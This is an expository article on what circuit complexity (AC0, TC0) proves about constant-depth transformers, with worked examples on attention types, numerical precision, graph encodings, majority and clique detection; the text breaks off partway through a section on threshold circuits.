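# Limits of constant-depth transformers on graph problems: what circuit complexity proves and what it does not

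## What are the circuits, transformers and graph inputs being compared?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It represents its input, usually text, as a sequence of vectors, one for each position, and transforms them through a stack of layers. Within a layer, every position can draw on information from the others. In a constant-depth transformer, the number of layers does not grow with the input, and the model produces its answer in one run through the stack, called a forward pass. The model computes all positions in a layer in parallel, so a longer input adds parallel work but no sequential steps. This raises the question of which problems such a model can solve with any choice of weights.

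Complexity theorists have studied a closely related question since the early 1980s. They proved that constant-depth Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates with a fixed number of levels, fail at some very simple tasks. If such a circuit can imitate a transformer layer by layer, the transformer fails at those tasks too. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) argues that circuits suit transformers better than the older yardstick of grammars and automata. An automaton processes a string one state change at a time, whereas a transformer runs a fixed number of wide, parallel stages.

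Many of the test problems are about graphs. A graph consists of vertices and edges that join pairs of vertices. The obvious method for checking whether a path leads from one vertex to another is to follow edges one at a time, which takes as many steps as the path has edges. A search for three vertices that are all joined to each other can instead examine every triple at once. The search for triples should therefore be easier for a model with few sequential steps. Circuit theory supports this guess with theorems, some fully proved and others dependent on conjectures. Below, n is the number of vertices in a graph and N is the length of an input.

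### Circuits and the classes they define

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops. Each gate applies AND, OR or NOT to input bits or the outputs of other gates, and one gate gives the circuit's output. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its fan-in is the largest number of inputs to any one gate. Its depth is the greatest number of gates that a signal can pass through on its way to the output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for every input length requires a circuit family, which has one circuit for each length N. Size and depth are then functions of N.

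Constant-depth circuits have gates of unlimited fan-in, meaning that a gate can take any number of inputs, because constant depth would be of little use otherwise. If every gate had two inputs, the output after d levels would depend on at most 2^d input bits, so a circuit would need 20 levels to take account of a million bits. With unlimited fan-in, a single OR gate can take all million as inputs. Transformers closely match this, since one position can draw on all N positions in a single layer.

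A circuit family with no link between its circuits can store a separate answer for each input length N, so it can answer even an undecidable question that depends only on N. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether the N-th Turing machine halts. A uniformity condition rules this out by requiring that one simple algorithm, such as a Turing machine with logarithmic memory, construct the right circuit from N.

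AC0, the weakest class of interest, contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size (at most N^c gates for some constant c), built from AND, OR and NOT gates of unlimited fan-in. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates allow a circuit to count. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) gives sorting, integer multiplication and integer division as examples of problems that are in TC0 but not in AC0.

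NC1 circuits have polynomial size and two-input gates, and their depth may grow in proportion to log N instead of staying constant. They can compute parity, which is whether a bit string has an odd number of ones. Five gates compute the parity of two bits. A circuit can pair up the N bits, compute the parity of each pair, pair up the results and continue until one bit remains. This takes about log N rounds, or three for 8 bits and twenty for a million. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) contains a machine-checked version of this balanced tree, with a size of at most 5N² when no gate's output feeds more than one other gate.

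Above the circuit classes come three classes that theorists define by Turing machines. L contains the problems that a deterministic machine can solve with memory proportional to log N. On a graph, that is room for a fixed number of vertex names and counters, but not for a list of the vertices already visited. NL is the same with a nondeterministic machine, which may guess its next move and succeeds if some series of guesses works. P contains everything solvable in polynomial time. With uniform circuit families, the six classes form a chain:

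AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P

Only the first inclusion is known to be strict, since majority is in TC0 but has no AC0 circuits. No one has proved whether the other four are strict. Most theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but this is unproven. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) relies on that belief for its hardness result and lists the question as a fundamental open problem. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that even TC0 = P remains possible. According to *Applicative theories can count* (Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis, 2026), it is not even known whether the functions computable in NC1 differ from those in the counting hierarchy, a tower of classes that contains P.

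The many AI-produced proofs of 2026 have not changed these boundaries. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of such results as of October, includes a proof that L = RL = BPL, which means that random choices give a logarithmic-memory machine no extra power. This equality does not separate any classes in the chain. In November, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow judged that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

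What is known about these circuit classes limits what anyone can prove about transformers. A proof that a problem lies outside AC0 can be unconditional, meaning that it relies on no unproven conjecture. But a proof that a problem in P lies outside TC0 would also show that TC0 ≠ P, which nobody has proved. Every such claim is therefore conditional today, meaning that it relies on a stated conjecture.

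### One transformer layer

A transformer first gives each position i a vector xᵢ, the sum of one vector for the token at that position and one for the position itself. A token is a word, symbol or other unit of input. The number of coordinates in xᵢ is the model's width. Each layer has one or more attention heads, which run in parallel, and a feed-forward step. Each head has its own four matrices, Q, K, V and U, whose entries are set during training and then stay fixed. In Kolaitis and Sengupta's version, a layer works as follows.

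1. Each head computes a score for every pair of positions, sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ) / √c, where c is the number of coordinates in Qxᵢ. A high score means that position j matters to position i.
2. The head turns the scores of position i into attention weights, which sum to one. In the softmax attention that real models use, αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ).
3. The head forms the weighted sum U Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Vxⱼ. The layer adds the results of all its heads to the old vector xᵢ, which gives yᵢ.
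4. The feed-forward step acts on each position separately. The new vector is yᵢ + B max(0, Ayᵢ + a) + b, where A and B are matrices, a and b are vectors, and the maximum applies to each coordinate.

Information moves between positions only in the weighted sum. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at one position, usually the final one, into a number between 0 and 1, and the answer is yes if that number is at least one half. Language models restrict attention so that position i draws only on positions up to i. Many proofs leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors to speed up training, but Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that the choice of how to model it can drastically change what the architecture can express.

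Theorists often replace the softmax with something simpler. Hard attention puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position and breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the leftmost. Average-hard attention divides the weight equally among all positions that tie for the highest score. Suppose four positions have the scores 2, 2, 0 and 1 and carry the values 1, 0, 1 and 1. Hard attention with the leftmost rule returns 1, the value at the first position. Average-hard attention returns the mean of the first two values, 0.5. Softmax attention gives the positions weights of about 0.40, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.15 and returns 0.60. If all scores are divided by a temperature, softmax attention approaches average-hard attention as the temperature falls to zero. Some researchers regard average-hard attention as a fair approximation to the behaviour of trained models.

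The difference matters because an average over many positions encodes a count. If every position has the same score and the values are bits, average-hard attention returns the proportion of ones in the whole input, while hard attention returns only the bit from a single position.

Precision is the number of bits in which the model stores each number. Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits, which is called constant precision. Strobl and colleagues explain that equal attention to N positions needs weights of 1/N, which round down to zero at constant precision when N is large. With 16 bits after the binary point, the smallest positive number is 1/65,536, so a head that rounds down cannot average evenly over more than 65,536 positions. Many proofs therefore assume log precision, in which the number of bits grows in proportion to log N. A million positions then need only about 20 bits if the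 constant of proportionality is one.

Width and precision together limit how much information a position can hold. Svete and colleagues call the product of the two the volume. It must grow at least logarithmically with N, since otherwise the model cannot give N positions N different labels. (Kolaitis and Sengupta use "width" for a product that also includes the number of heads; here it means only the number of coordinates.) If the width grows with N, the matrices grow too, so each length needs its own model. Such families of models need a uniformity condition for the same reason circuits do.

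A transformer's attention type and numerical precision determine which circuit class to compare it with. In the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect, transformers with hard attention or constant precision stay within AC0, while those with log precision and either average-hard or softmax attention stay within TC0.

### How a graph reaches the model

A transformer takes a sequence as input, so a graph must be written as one. For example, a graph with vertices 1, 2, 3 and 4 could have edges joining 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 3, with no edges at vertex 4. The table lists the adjacency bits for the vertex pairs in the order 12, 13, 14, 23, 24, 34.

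| Encoding | The four-vertex graph | Input length N |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacency bits, one per pair of vertices | 1 1 0 1 0 0 | n(n−1)/2, here 6 |
| Edge list, one token per edge | (1,2) (1,3) (2,3) | number of edges, here 3 |
| Adjacency rows, one token per vertex | (0,1,1,0) (1,0,1,0) (1,1,0,0) (0,0,0,0) | n, here 4 |

Circuit theorists usually work with adjacency bits, as *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) does for clique detection. An edge list is closer to how a person would describe a graph to a chatbot. It omits vertices with no edges, such as vertex 4, so the input must also state the number of vertices, and a question about a path from s to t must name s and t. Some papers give each endpoint its own token, which doubles N. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) uses adjacency rows for its main theorems,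 so token i is the i-th row of the adjacency matrix, a vector of n zeros and ones. This keeps the sequence short, but the width has to grow with n, so a model built for 100 vertices cannot take a graph with 101.

Graph input formats differ greatly in length. A graph with 1,000 vertices and 3,000 edges takes 499,500 adjacency bits, 3,000 edge tokens, or 1,000 rows of 1,000 coordinates each.

The choice of encoding hardly matters for circuits, because they can easily convert between an edge list and adjacency bits. To recover the adjacency bit for the pair (u,v) from an edge list, a circuit compares every entry with (u,v) and takes the OR of the results, which needs only constant depth and polynomial size. To convert in the other direction, it can reserve one slot per pair and leave the slot blank if the edge is absent. The encoding matters more for a transformer with a given number of layers,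 because it fixes both the number of positions and what each of them holds at the start. *Lost in Tokenization* (2026) proves that a graph computation that a shallow transformer can do under one encoding may require a much deeper one under another, so a theorem about transformers and graphs needs to specify the encoding. The paper compares adjacency data with two derived formats, one based on random walks and one on the eigenvectors of a matrix of the graph, and shows that a transformer of limited depth cannot in general convert one format into another.

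### What "cannot solve" means

A model solves a problem if it gives the right answer on every input of every length. Transformers of some kind cannot solve a problem if every model of that kind, with any fixed number of layers and heads and any weights, is wrong on some input. If the width or precision may grow with N, "model" means a uniform family of transformers, and the claim is that no such family is right at all lengths.

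This guarantees only that an error occurs at some input length, which may be longer than anyone will ever use. A lookup table is enough for any single length, and Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) note in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a constant-depth network can always memorise every answer if it is exceptionally wide. For graphs on ten vertices, the table would have 2^45 entries, about 35 trillion. Real models do have a longest input, but Strobl and colleagues defend studying unlimited lengths because a fixed maximum turns every problem into a finite list and erases most differences between classes, and because the maximum in actual products keeps rising. The theorems describe how the necessary resources grow with input length, so judging one model at one length also requires the constants.

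Errors may also be rare. Suppose that each pair of 20 vertices has an edge with probability one half, independently of the others. Fewer than one such graph in 20,000 is disconnected, so a model that always answers "connected" is right more than 99.99 per cent of the time. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) grade tasks by how often shallow circuits (here TC0, or AC0 at constant precision) must fail. A task is hard in the worst case if no family of these circuits is right on every input. It is hard on average if every such family fails on at least some fixed fraction of long inputs, and maximally hard if none does noticeably better than guessing. They observe that if a task is hard only in the worst case, a shallow circuit can still succeed on all but a vanishing share of inputs. Results stated without a distribution of inputs concern the worst case.

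A claim that a transformer "can" solve a problem means that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

AC0-type circuits need exponential size to compute parity. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that such a circuit of depth h must have at least 2^(c·N^(1/(h−1))) gates for some positive constant c, whether or not the family is uniform. Connectivity, the question of whether paths join all the vertices of a graph, is at least as hard for these circuits, because one can rewrite parity as a question about paths. Strobl and colleagues record that connectivity in undirected graphs is among the hardest problems in L, so it lies outside TC0 if NC1 ≠ L, which is unproved.

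The k-clique problem asks whether a graph has k vertices that are all joined to one another. For fixed k, a circuit can use one AND gate for each set of k vertices and a single OR gate on top. For the four-vertex graph above with k = 3, the circuit has four AND gates, and the one for vertices 1, 2 and 3 outputs 1. In general, the circuit has depth two and (n choose k) + 1 gates. This number is polynomial in n, but it exceeds eight trillion for k = 5 and n = 1,000. Benjamin Rossman proved in 2008 that circuits of any constant depth need more than n^(k/4) gates, and Chukhin has extended this bound to cliques that grow with the graph.

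| Problem | AC0 | TC0 | What the entry rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | outside | inside | proved; majority gates can count the ones |
| Connectivity of a graph | outside | outside, by conjecture | the AC0 entry is proved; the TC0 entry follows if NC1 ≠ L |
| k-clique, k fixed | inside | inside | proved; AC0 circuits need more than n^(k/4) gates for large n |

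## Which transformers are no more powerful than AC0 circuits?

A transformer is no more powerful than AC0 circuits if, for every input length N, a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size gives the transformer's answer on every input. Most of a layer is easy to simulate because it involves only one or two positions at a time. Attention is harder because a single output can depend on all N positions. AC0 circuits can still simulate hard attention at any precision and softmax attention at constant precision.

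Both proofs use lookup tables. Any function from m bits to one bit has a depth-three circuit, with NOT gates at the bottom, one AND gate for each input on which the function equals 1, and a single OR gate on top. This can take 2^m AND gates, which is far too many if m = N. But if m is at most c log₂ N for some constant c, written m = O(log N), then 2^m is at most N^c, which is polynomial. A constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit can therefore compute any function of O(log N) bits.

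### Hard attention

Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, proved that every language recognized by a hard-attention transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads is in AC0. Apart from these limits, the only real restriction on the model is hard attention, with ties going to the leftmost position. The vector at each position may contain numbers of unlimited precision, and the scoring rule, feed-forward step and position encoding may be arbitrary functions. The theorem implies Michael Hahn's 2020 result that such models cannot compute parity.

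Even if vectors have unlimited precision, only a limited number of different vectors can occur on inputs of length N. At the start, a vector depends only on the symbol, its position and N, so σ different symbols allow at most σN vectors. In one layer, each of the H heads copies one old vector, so the new vector depends on H + 1 old ones, the position's own and the H copies. This allows at most (σN)^(H+1) different vectors after one layer and (σN)^((H+1)^K) after K layers. For fixed H and K, this number is polynomial in N, so O(log N) bits are enough to identify the vector at a position.

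Hao and colleagues replace each vector by a record of the symbols and positions it came from. One of their examples is a two-layer, one-head model that recognises palindromes. Its input here is "abcca" followed by an end marker at position 6. In the first layer, each position attends to its mirror image, which reveals that the b at position 2 does not match the c at position 4. In the second layer, the end marker attends to the leftmost mismatch. The record at position 6 then has four entries: the end marker (twice), the b at position 2 and the c at position 4. A lookup table can recover the original vector from these entries, whatever that vector contained. In an input with a million positions, storing the four positions would take 80 bits.

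The attention scores may also have unlimited precision, but only their order matters. For each N there are finitely many pairs of records, so the circuit's designer can sort all possible scores in advance and replace each one with its rank, which again takes O(log N) bits. The circuit then simulates a layer in five steps.

1. For each head and each pair of positions i and j, a lookup table gives the rank of the score sᵢⱼ. This has depth 3.
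2. For each i and each pair of positions j and j′, another table outputs 1 if sᵢⱼ is at least sᵢⱼ′. This adds 3 to the depth.
3. For each j, an AND gate combines the comparisons of j with all other positions. Its output mⱼ is 1 if no position has a higher score than j. This adds 1.
4. For each j, an AND gate combines mⱼ with the negation of mⱼ′ for every earlier position j′. Its output zⱼ is 1 only at the leftmost highest-scoring position. This adds 2.
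5. AND gates combine zⱼ with each bit of the record at position j, and OR gates collect the results over all j. Exactly one zⱼ is 1, so the output is the record at that position. This adds 2.

For the scores 2, 2, 0 and 1 from the earlier example, step 3 gives 1, 1, 0, 0; step 4 gives 1, 0, 0, 0; and step 5 returns the value at the first position.

The circuit does this for all positions and heads in parallel, so each layer adds 11 to the depth. A final table turns the last position's record into a yes-or-no answer, which adds 3. A model with K layers therefore has a circuit of depth 11K + 3, however long the input is.

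The proof fails if a head averages over tied positions instead of choosing one. The average can depend on any subset of the positions, so the number of possible vectors can grow exponentially with N, and O(log N) bits no longer suffice to encode one. The theorem is false for average-hard attention, because averaging over all positions lets a transformer decide majority, which AC0 circuits cannot do.

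### Softmax attention at constant precision

Softmax attention gives some weight to every position, so its output is not a copy of any one vector. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) limits the precision instead, and proves that a constant-depth transformer lies in AC0 if it stores every number in a fixed number of bits, even if its width grows polynomially with N.

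Each multiplication, exponential and division involves only a fixed number of bits, so a small lookup table can perform it. The obstacle is that a head must add N exponentials to get the softmax denominator, and then add N weighted values. Computing either sum exactly would require counting, which AC0 circuits cannot do.

In Li and colleagues' model, a transformer adds numbers from left to right and rounds after every addition. Each number has a sign, a significand that holds its leading digits, and an exponent that sets its scale. The transformer rounds to the nearest number it can represent and breaks ties in favour of the smaller absolute value. If a result is too large, it becomes the largest representable number.

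With two bits for the significand and three for the exponent, the available non-negative whole numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12. If the model adds a series of ones, the running total reaches 4 after four additions. The next exact result would be 5, which is halfway between 4 and 6 and rounds back to 4. Each later addition also rounds back to 4, so the total never gets past 4, even though larger numbers are available. The table compares this rule with two alternatives.

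| Number of ones added | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding after every addition | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Exact addition, one rounding at the end | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Two-bit wrap-around, where 3 + 1 = 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

This limits what an attention head can compute about its input. If all scores are zero, each exponential is 1 and the denominator stops growing at 4, so every position gets weight ¼ when N is at least 4. If the values are bits, the head returns ¼ of the number of 1s, up to a maximum of 1. Its output is therefore the same for all inputs with four or more 1s, though it differs between inputs with zero, one, two and three.

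Negative terms do not restore the count lost to rounding. Six terms of +1 followed by five terms of −1 have an exact sum of 1. With rounding, the total reaches 4, stays there for two more terms and then falls to −1. More bits raise the limit but do not remove it. With 11 significant bits, as in a common 16-bit format, a sum of ones stops growing at 2,048.

These examples show that counting fails for particular sums, but the theorem requires a circuit for every possible series of terms. Li and colleagues therefore treat the sum as an automaton whose state is the running total. Each new term y changes the state from x to the rounded value of x + y. The key property is that rounded addition preserves order. If one total is larger than another, adding the same term to both and rounding can make them equal but cannot reverse their order.

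Order preservation rules out counting in cycles, which parity requires. A machine that tracks parity has two states, "even" and "odd", and each 1 in the input switches it from one to the other. Suppose the model adds the same block of terms repeatedly. If the first block raises the total or leaves it unchanged, order preservation ensures that no later block lowers it, and if the first block lowers the total, no later block raises it. Since there are only finitely many possible totals, the total after each block eventually stops changing. Automata with this property are called counter-free.

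Classical results show how to simulate a counter-free automaton with a constant-depth circuit. The automaton breaks down into a chain of simpler machines, in which each input symbol either leaves the state unchanged or resets it to a particular value. Each machine's current state therefore depends only on its most recent reset, which a circuit can find in constant depth, much as it finds the leftmost highest score in hard attention. Each machine also takes the states of the earlier ones as input, so their circuits are stacked. The total depth stays constant because the number of machines depends on the number of possible totals, not on N.

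### Which assumptions the theorems need

| | Hard attention | Softmax attention at constant precision |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and heads | a fixed number | a fixed number |
| Significand and exponent bits | no limit | a fixed number of each |
| Rounding | any rule, or none | after every addition; overflow gives the largest number |
| Width | no limit | polynomial in N |
| Position encodings | any function of the position and N | the same, within the available precision |
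| Changes that break the theorem | averaging over ties | precision that grows with log N; exact sums; wrap-around |

If the model computed each sum exactly and rounded only the result, constant precision would no longer keep it in AC0. Suppose each 1 in the input contributes +1, each 0 contributes −1, and all scores are equal. The denominator would round to the largest available number, leaving every position with the same small positive weight. The exact weighted sum would then be positive precisely when the 1s outnumber the 0s, so the head would decide majority.

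The theorem also fails for wrap-around arithmetic, in which a total that passes the maximum starts again from the bottom. This arithmetic does not preserve order. In the two-bit example, 3 is larger than 2, but adding 1 to each gives 0 and 3. The lowest bit of such a total gives the parity of the number of ones. According to *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025), constant-precision transformers with wrap-around lie in ACC0 instead. This class adds gates to AC0 that test whether the number of ones among their inputs is divisible by some fixed number.

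The rule for ties does not matter, because rounding preserves the order of the numbers either way. Svete and colleagues round ties to the larger absolute value, and Li and colleagues round them to the smaller. In the two-bit example, the sum of ones would stop at 8 under the larger-value rule. The sequence of additions may matter. Li and colleagues' proof covers adding numbers one at a time from left to right, but they leave open the case in which the model adds numbers in pairs and then adds the results in pairs.

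The proof fails if precision grows with log N, because the number of possible totals then grows with N, and the circuit's depth grows with it. The theorem is also false at that precision, since Li and colleagues show that log N bits are enough for a rounded sum to compute majority. To confine a model to AC0, the limit has to apply to the activations, the numbers the model computes from its input, and not only to the weights. London and Kanade find that models with constant-precision weights and log-precision activations can still compute everything in TC0, given enough padding tokens and feed-forward steps that can apply exact thresholds.

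Svete and colleagues place constant-precision transformers with softmax or average-hard attention in AC0, for any width up to a polynomial in N. Averaging over ties therefore takes a model out of AC0 only if its precision can grow. Their printed proof places the averaging step only in TC0, even at constant precision, which is too weak to prove the theorem and looks like a slip. The AC0 bound does follow if the model rounds after every addition, both when counting the tied positions and when summing their values.

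Their results are for fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent bits, and they warn that the upper bounds may not hold for floating point. Li and colleagues' theorem covers floating point at constant precision, because it allows any fixed number of exponent bits.

Both theorems hold for any position encodings, because these depend on the position and on N but not on the input symbols, so they enter the circuit as constants. Encodings can still help the model. Svete and colleagues use them to supply quotients and remainders that a constant-precision transformer could not compute. If a Turing machine with logarithmic memory can produce the encodings and the weights, the circuit family for constant precision is also uniform. With arbitrary encodings, the family may be non-uniform, but Håstad's lower bound for parity still applies.

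Layer normalisation does not change the conclusion in either case. Hao and colleagues already allow any function of a position's vector, including normalisation. At constant precision and logarithmic width, the vector has O(log N) bits, so a lookup table can normalise it.

Constant-precision transformers can also reach the AC0 limit. Li and colleagues prove that every problem in AC0 can be solved by some family of constant-precision transformers with polynomial width. With logarithmic width, this holds only with padding tokens. Svete and colleagues report that unpadded models with constant width and precision correspond only to a small fragment of first-order logic.

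### How large the circuits are

To apply a lower bound such as Rossman's for cliques to a transformer, we need to know how the size of the simulating circuit grows as a power of N. The counts below are upper bounds that ignore constant factors and powers of log N.

For hard attention, nearly all of the circuit's gates are in its lookup tables, provided that the circuit compares ranks bit by bit instead of by table. The last layer has HN² score tables. Each has one row for every pair of records from the previous layer, or (σN)^(2(H+1)^(K−1)) rows. The table for the final answer has up to (σN)^((H+1)^K) rows. Together, these tables need at most about N^((H+1)^K + 2) gates. This is N⁴ for one layer with one head and N⁶ for two such layers, but for 12 layers with 12 heads each, the exponent is about 23 trillion.

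The exponents are this large because the vectors can be of unlimited size. If every vector fits into c log₂ N bits, the circuit can store the vectors instead of their histories. Each position then needs a table that combines its own vector with the H copied ones, and each pair of positions needs a table of scores for their two vectors. The circuit's total size is at most about N^((H+1)c + 2), so the exponent no longer grows with the number of layers.

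At constant precision, the count uses a 1983 theorem by Chandra and colleagues, which Li and colleagues cite. The theorem gives a constant-depth circuit of size O(m³) for a counter-free automaton that reads m symbols, and hence for a rounded sum of m terms. Three groups of sums matter in a transformer of width D.

| Sums in each layer | How many | Terms in each | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax denominators and weighted values | about DN | N | DN⁴ |
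| Attention scores | N² | D | N²D³ |
| Matrix products at single positions | about DN | D | ND⁴ |

If the width is proportional to log N, the circuit has about N⁴ gates. The number of layers, heads and bits changes only the constant factor, which can be very large because it depends on the number of possible totals. For a graph with n vertices written as adjacency bits, N is about n²/2, so the circuit has about n⁸ gates. With adjacency rows, N = n and the width is proportional to n, so each of the three groups needs about n⁵ gates.

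The exponent also stays fixed if a procedure runs the model a constant number of times. He and colleagues bound the size of the combined circuit by N^s, where s depends only on the model and the procedure.

Constant-precision transformers with logarithmic width and no padding cannot solve every problem in non-uniform AC0. Any such model can be simulated by a circuit with about N⁴ gates. But for every fixed power of N, AC0 contains problems that need more gates, because AC0 formulas of a larger polynomial size outnumber all circuits of the smaller size. London and Kanade use this argument to separate these models from AC0. The argument does not carry over directly to uniform families, for which no comparable size hierarchy is known.

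## What can attention compute that AC0 circuits cannot?

The standard example is majority, which means deciding whether more than half of the bits in a string are 1. No AC0 circuit family can do this, but Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021) showed in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* that a single attention head can. If the matrices Q and K are zero, all scores are equal, so the head returns the fraction of ones, which the model then compares with one half. Softmax and average-hard attention, which the paper calls "saturated", behave identically here.

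A graph with five vertices has 10 possible edges. Suppose its adjacency bits, in the order 12, 13, 14, 15, 23, 24, 25, 34, 35, 45, are 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1. Six of the ten bits are 1, so the head returns 0.6, and the graph has more than half of its possible edges. Without the edge between 4 and 5, the head returns 0.5, and the graph no longer has more than half.

Majority lies outside AC0 because a circuit for majority can be turned into one for parity. A majority circuit can test whether at least 4 of 10 bits are 1 if three constant ones are added to the input. The 13 bits then have a majority of ones exactly when at least 4 of the original 10 are 1. For thresholds above half, the added bits are zeros instead. A circuit can test every threshold k in parallel, and the number of ones is exactly k if "at least k" holds and "at least k + 1" does not. An OR over the odd values of k gives parity.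 This construction adds a constant to the depth and multiplies the size by about N, so Håstad's exponential lower bound for parity implies an exponential lower bound for majority.

Merrill and colleagues also show that standard components can make the final comparison between the numbers of ones and zeros. The model computes the pair (d, 0), where d is the fraction of ones minus the fraction of zeros, and applies layer normalisation. If d is 0.2, the pair has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, so it becomes (1, −1). A surplus of two ones among a million bits gives (0.000002, 0), which also becomes (1, −1). In practice, layer normalisation adds a small constant to the variance, which weakens this amplification when the surplus is tiny.

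### How much precision counting needs

An input with N/2 ones and an input with N/2 + 1 ones have averages that differ by 1/N. If the model keeps b bits after the binary point and rounds to the nearest available number, 1/2 + 1/N rounds to 1/2 once 1/N is smaller than 2^−(b+1). The model therefore needs about log₂ N − 1 bits to distinguish these inputs, which rounds up to 3 bits for N = 10 and 19 bits for N = 1,000,000. With two bits, the head in the example would return 0.5 instead of 0.6.

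Storing the running total exactly still takes about log₂ N bits if each 1 counts as +1 and each 0 as −1. The final totals in the two cases are then 2 and 0, which are easy to tell apart, but the running total exceeds N/2 along the way if all the ones come first.

Floating-point numbers can represent the weight 1/N itself with far fewer bits. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove that equal weights round to zero if the precision is below log log N. By their formula, float16 allows uniform attention over up to 2^26 positions, about 67 million, and bfloat16, which has more exponent bits, allows it over up to 2^134. They conclude that practical transformers have enough precision for uniform attention.

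However, a nonzero weight does not guarantee an accurate average. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers just above one half are 1/256 apart. A head that stores its average in this format can distinguish N/2 ones from N/2 + 1 ones among the N adjacency bits of a 32-vertex graph (N = 496), but not of a 33-vertex graph (N = 528).

### Trained models and majority

Merrill and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on majority, using strings with an average length of 50 for training and up to 250 for testing. The models learned the task and generalized to longer strings, but how well they generalized depended on the position encoding. Models with no position encoding did best, those with learned encodings came second, and those with the original sinusoidal encoding did worst.

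This was early evidence that the AC0 limit does not describe trained transformers. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) have since found that four-layer models learn majority on strings of up to 256 bits. Some models trained on strings of at most 32 bits also succeeded at 256. None of the pretrained language models they tested without reasoning met the same standard at 128 bits.

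That standard was 90 per cent accuracy after a correction for guessing, which allows errors on near ties. Majority is hard for AC0 because of near ties. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1983 that AC0 circuits can distinguish, for example, strings with 60 per cent ones from strings with 40 per cent. The experiments are therefore good evidence that training produces models that aggregate the whole input, but weaker evidence that these models compute exact majority.

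### What counting gives on graphs

The model can compute the number of edges by multiplying the average of all adjacency bits by the number of vertex pairs. A head can also average over selected positions. To find the degree of vertex 1 (the number of edges at that vertex), it gives the highest score to the positions for pairs 12, 13, 14 and 15. In the five-vertex example, average-hard attention returns 0.75, so the degree is 4 × 0.75 = 3.

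An edge list requires a different method, because the edges at a vertex can be anywhere in the list. One method adds a marker token that always ties for the highest score. The marker has value 1 and the edges have value 0, so a head that averages equally over the marker and d matching edges returns 1/(d + 1). One head can match the first endpoint of each edge and another the second. For vertex 2 and the list (1,2), (1,3), (2,3), each head matches one edge and returns 1/2, so the degree is 1 + 1 = 2. If each vertex has a different name of about log₂ n coordinates, each +1 or −1, the dot product of two names is largest exactly when they are the same. The width therefore needs to grow only with log n.

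Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues prove in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) that one layer of logarithmic width can count vertices and edges, compute degrees and check whether a given edge exists. The input has one token per vertex and one per edge. The feed-forward step can be any function, so it can convert 1/(d + 1) into d.

Some of these tasks require counting only up to a constant, which AC0 circuits can do. For example, an AC0 circuit can test whether a vertex has degree at least 3, using one AND gate for each set of three possible neighbours. But testing whether a vertex is joined to more than half of the others means computing majority on n − 1 bits, which AC0 circuits cannot do.

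Triangles show the same contrast. AC0 circuits can detect a triangle, but deciding whether more than half of all vertex triples are triangles requires counting. A transformer can do this if it has a position for every triple. At each such position, three heads fetch the three adjacency bits and the feed-forward step computes their AND. A head in the next layer averages the results. The five-vertex graph has 10 triples, of which only {1, 2, 3} is a triangle, so the average is 0.1.

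A graph with 1,000 vertices has 166,167,000 triples but only 499,500 adjacency bits, so the model needs extra positions to have one for each triple. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) add these positions as padding tokens in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*. For an input of length N, N^k padding tokens give the model one position for each k-tuple of input positions, and attention can take majority votes over these tuples. With enough padding, transformers with average-hard attention can solve exactly the problems in TC0.

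Wider vectors can replace the extra positions. If each vertex's vector holds its row of the adjacency matrix A, a head at vertex i can average the rows of i's neighbours. Multiplying this average by the degree of i gives row i of A², and repeating the step gives row i of A³. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a graph with n vertices, width proportional to n and a number of layers proportional to L are enough to compute A^L.

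The i-th diagonal entry of A³ counts the three-step walks from vertex i back to itself. Each triangle produces six such walks, two directions from each of its three vertices. The number of triangles is therefore one sixth of the sum of the diagonal, a formula that *Lost in Tokenization* also uses. In the example, the diagonal is 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, which gives one triangle.

### Why threshold circuits can simulate attention

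Transformers that can count go beyond AC0, but at log precision they stay within TC0. Merrill and colleagues proved the TC0 bound for average-hard attention by changing the part of the hard-attention circuit that fails. Their circuit computes one head at position i as follows.

1. Lookup tables compute the scores, and comparisons find the highest one.
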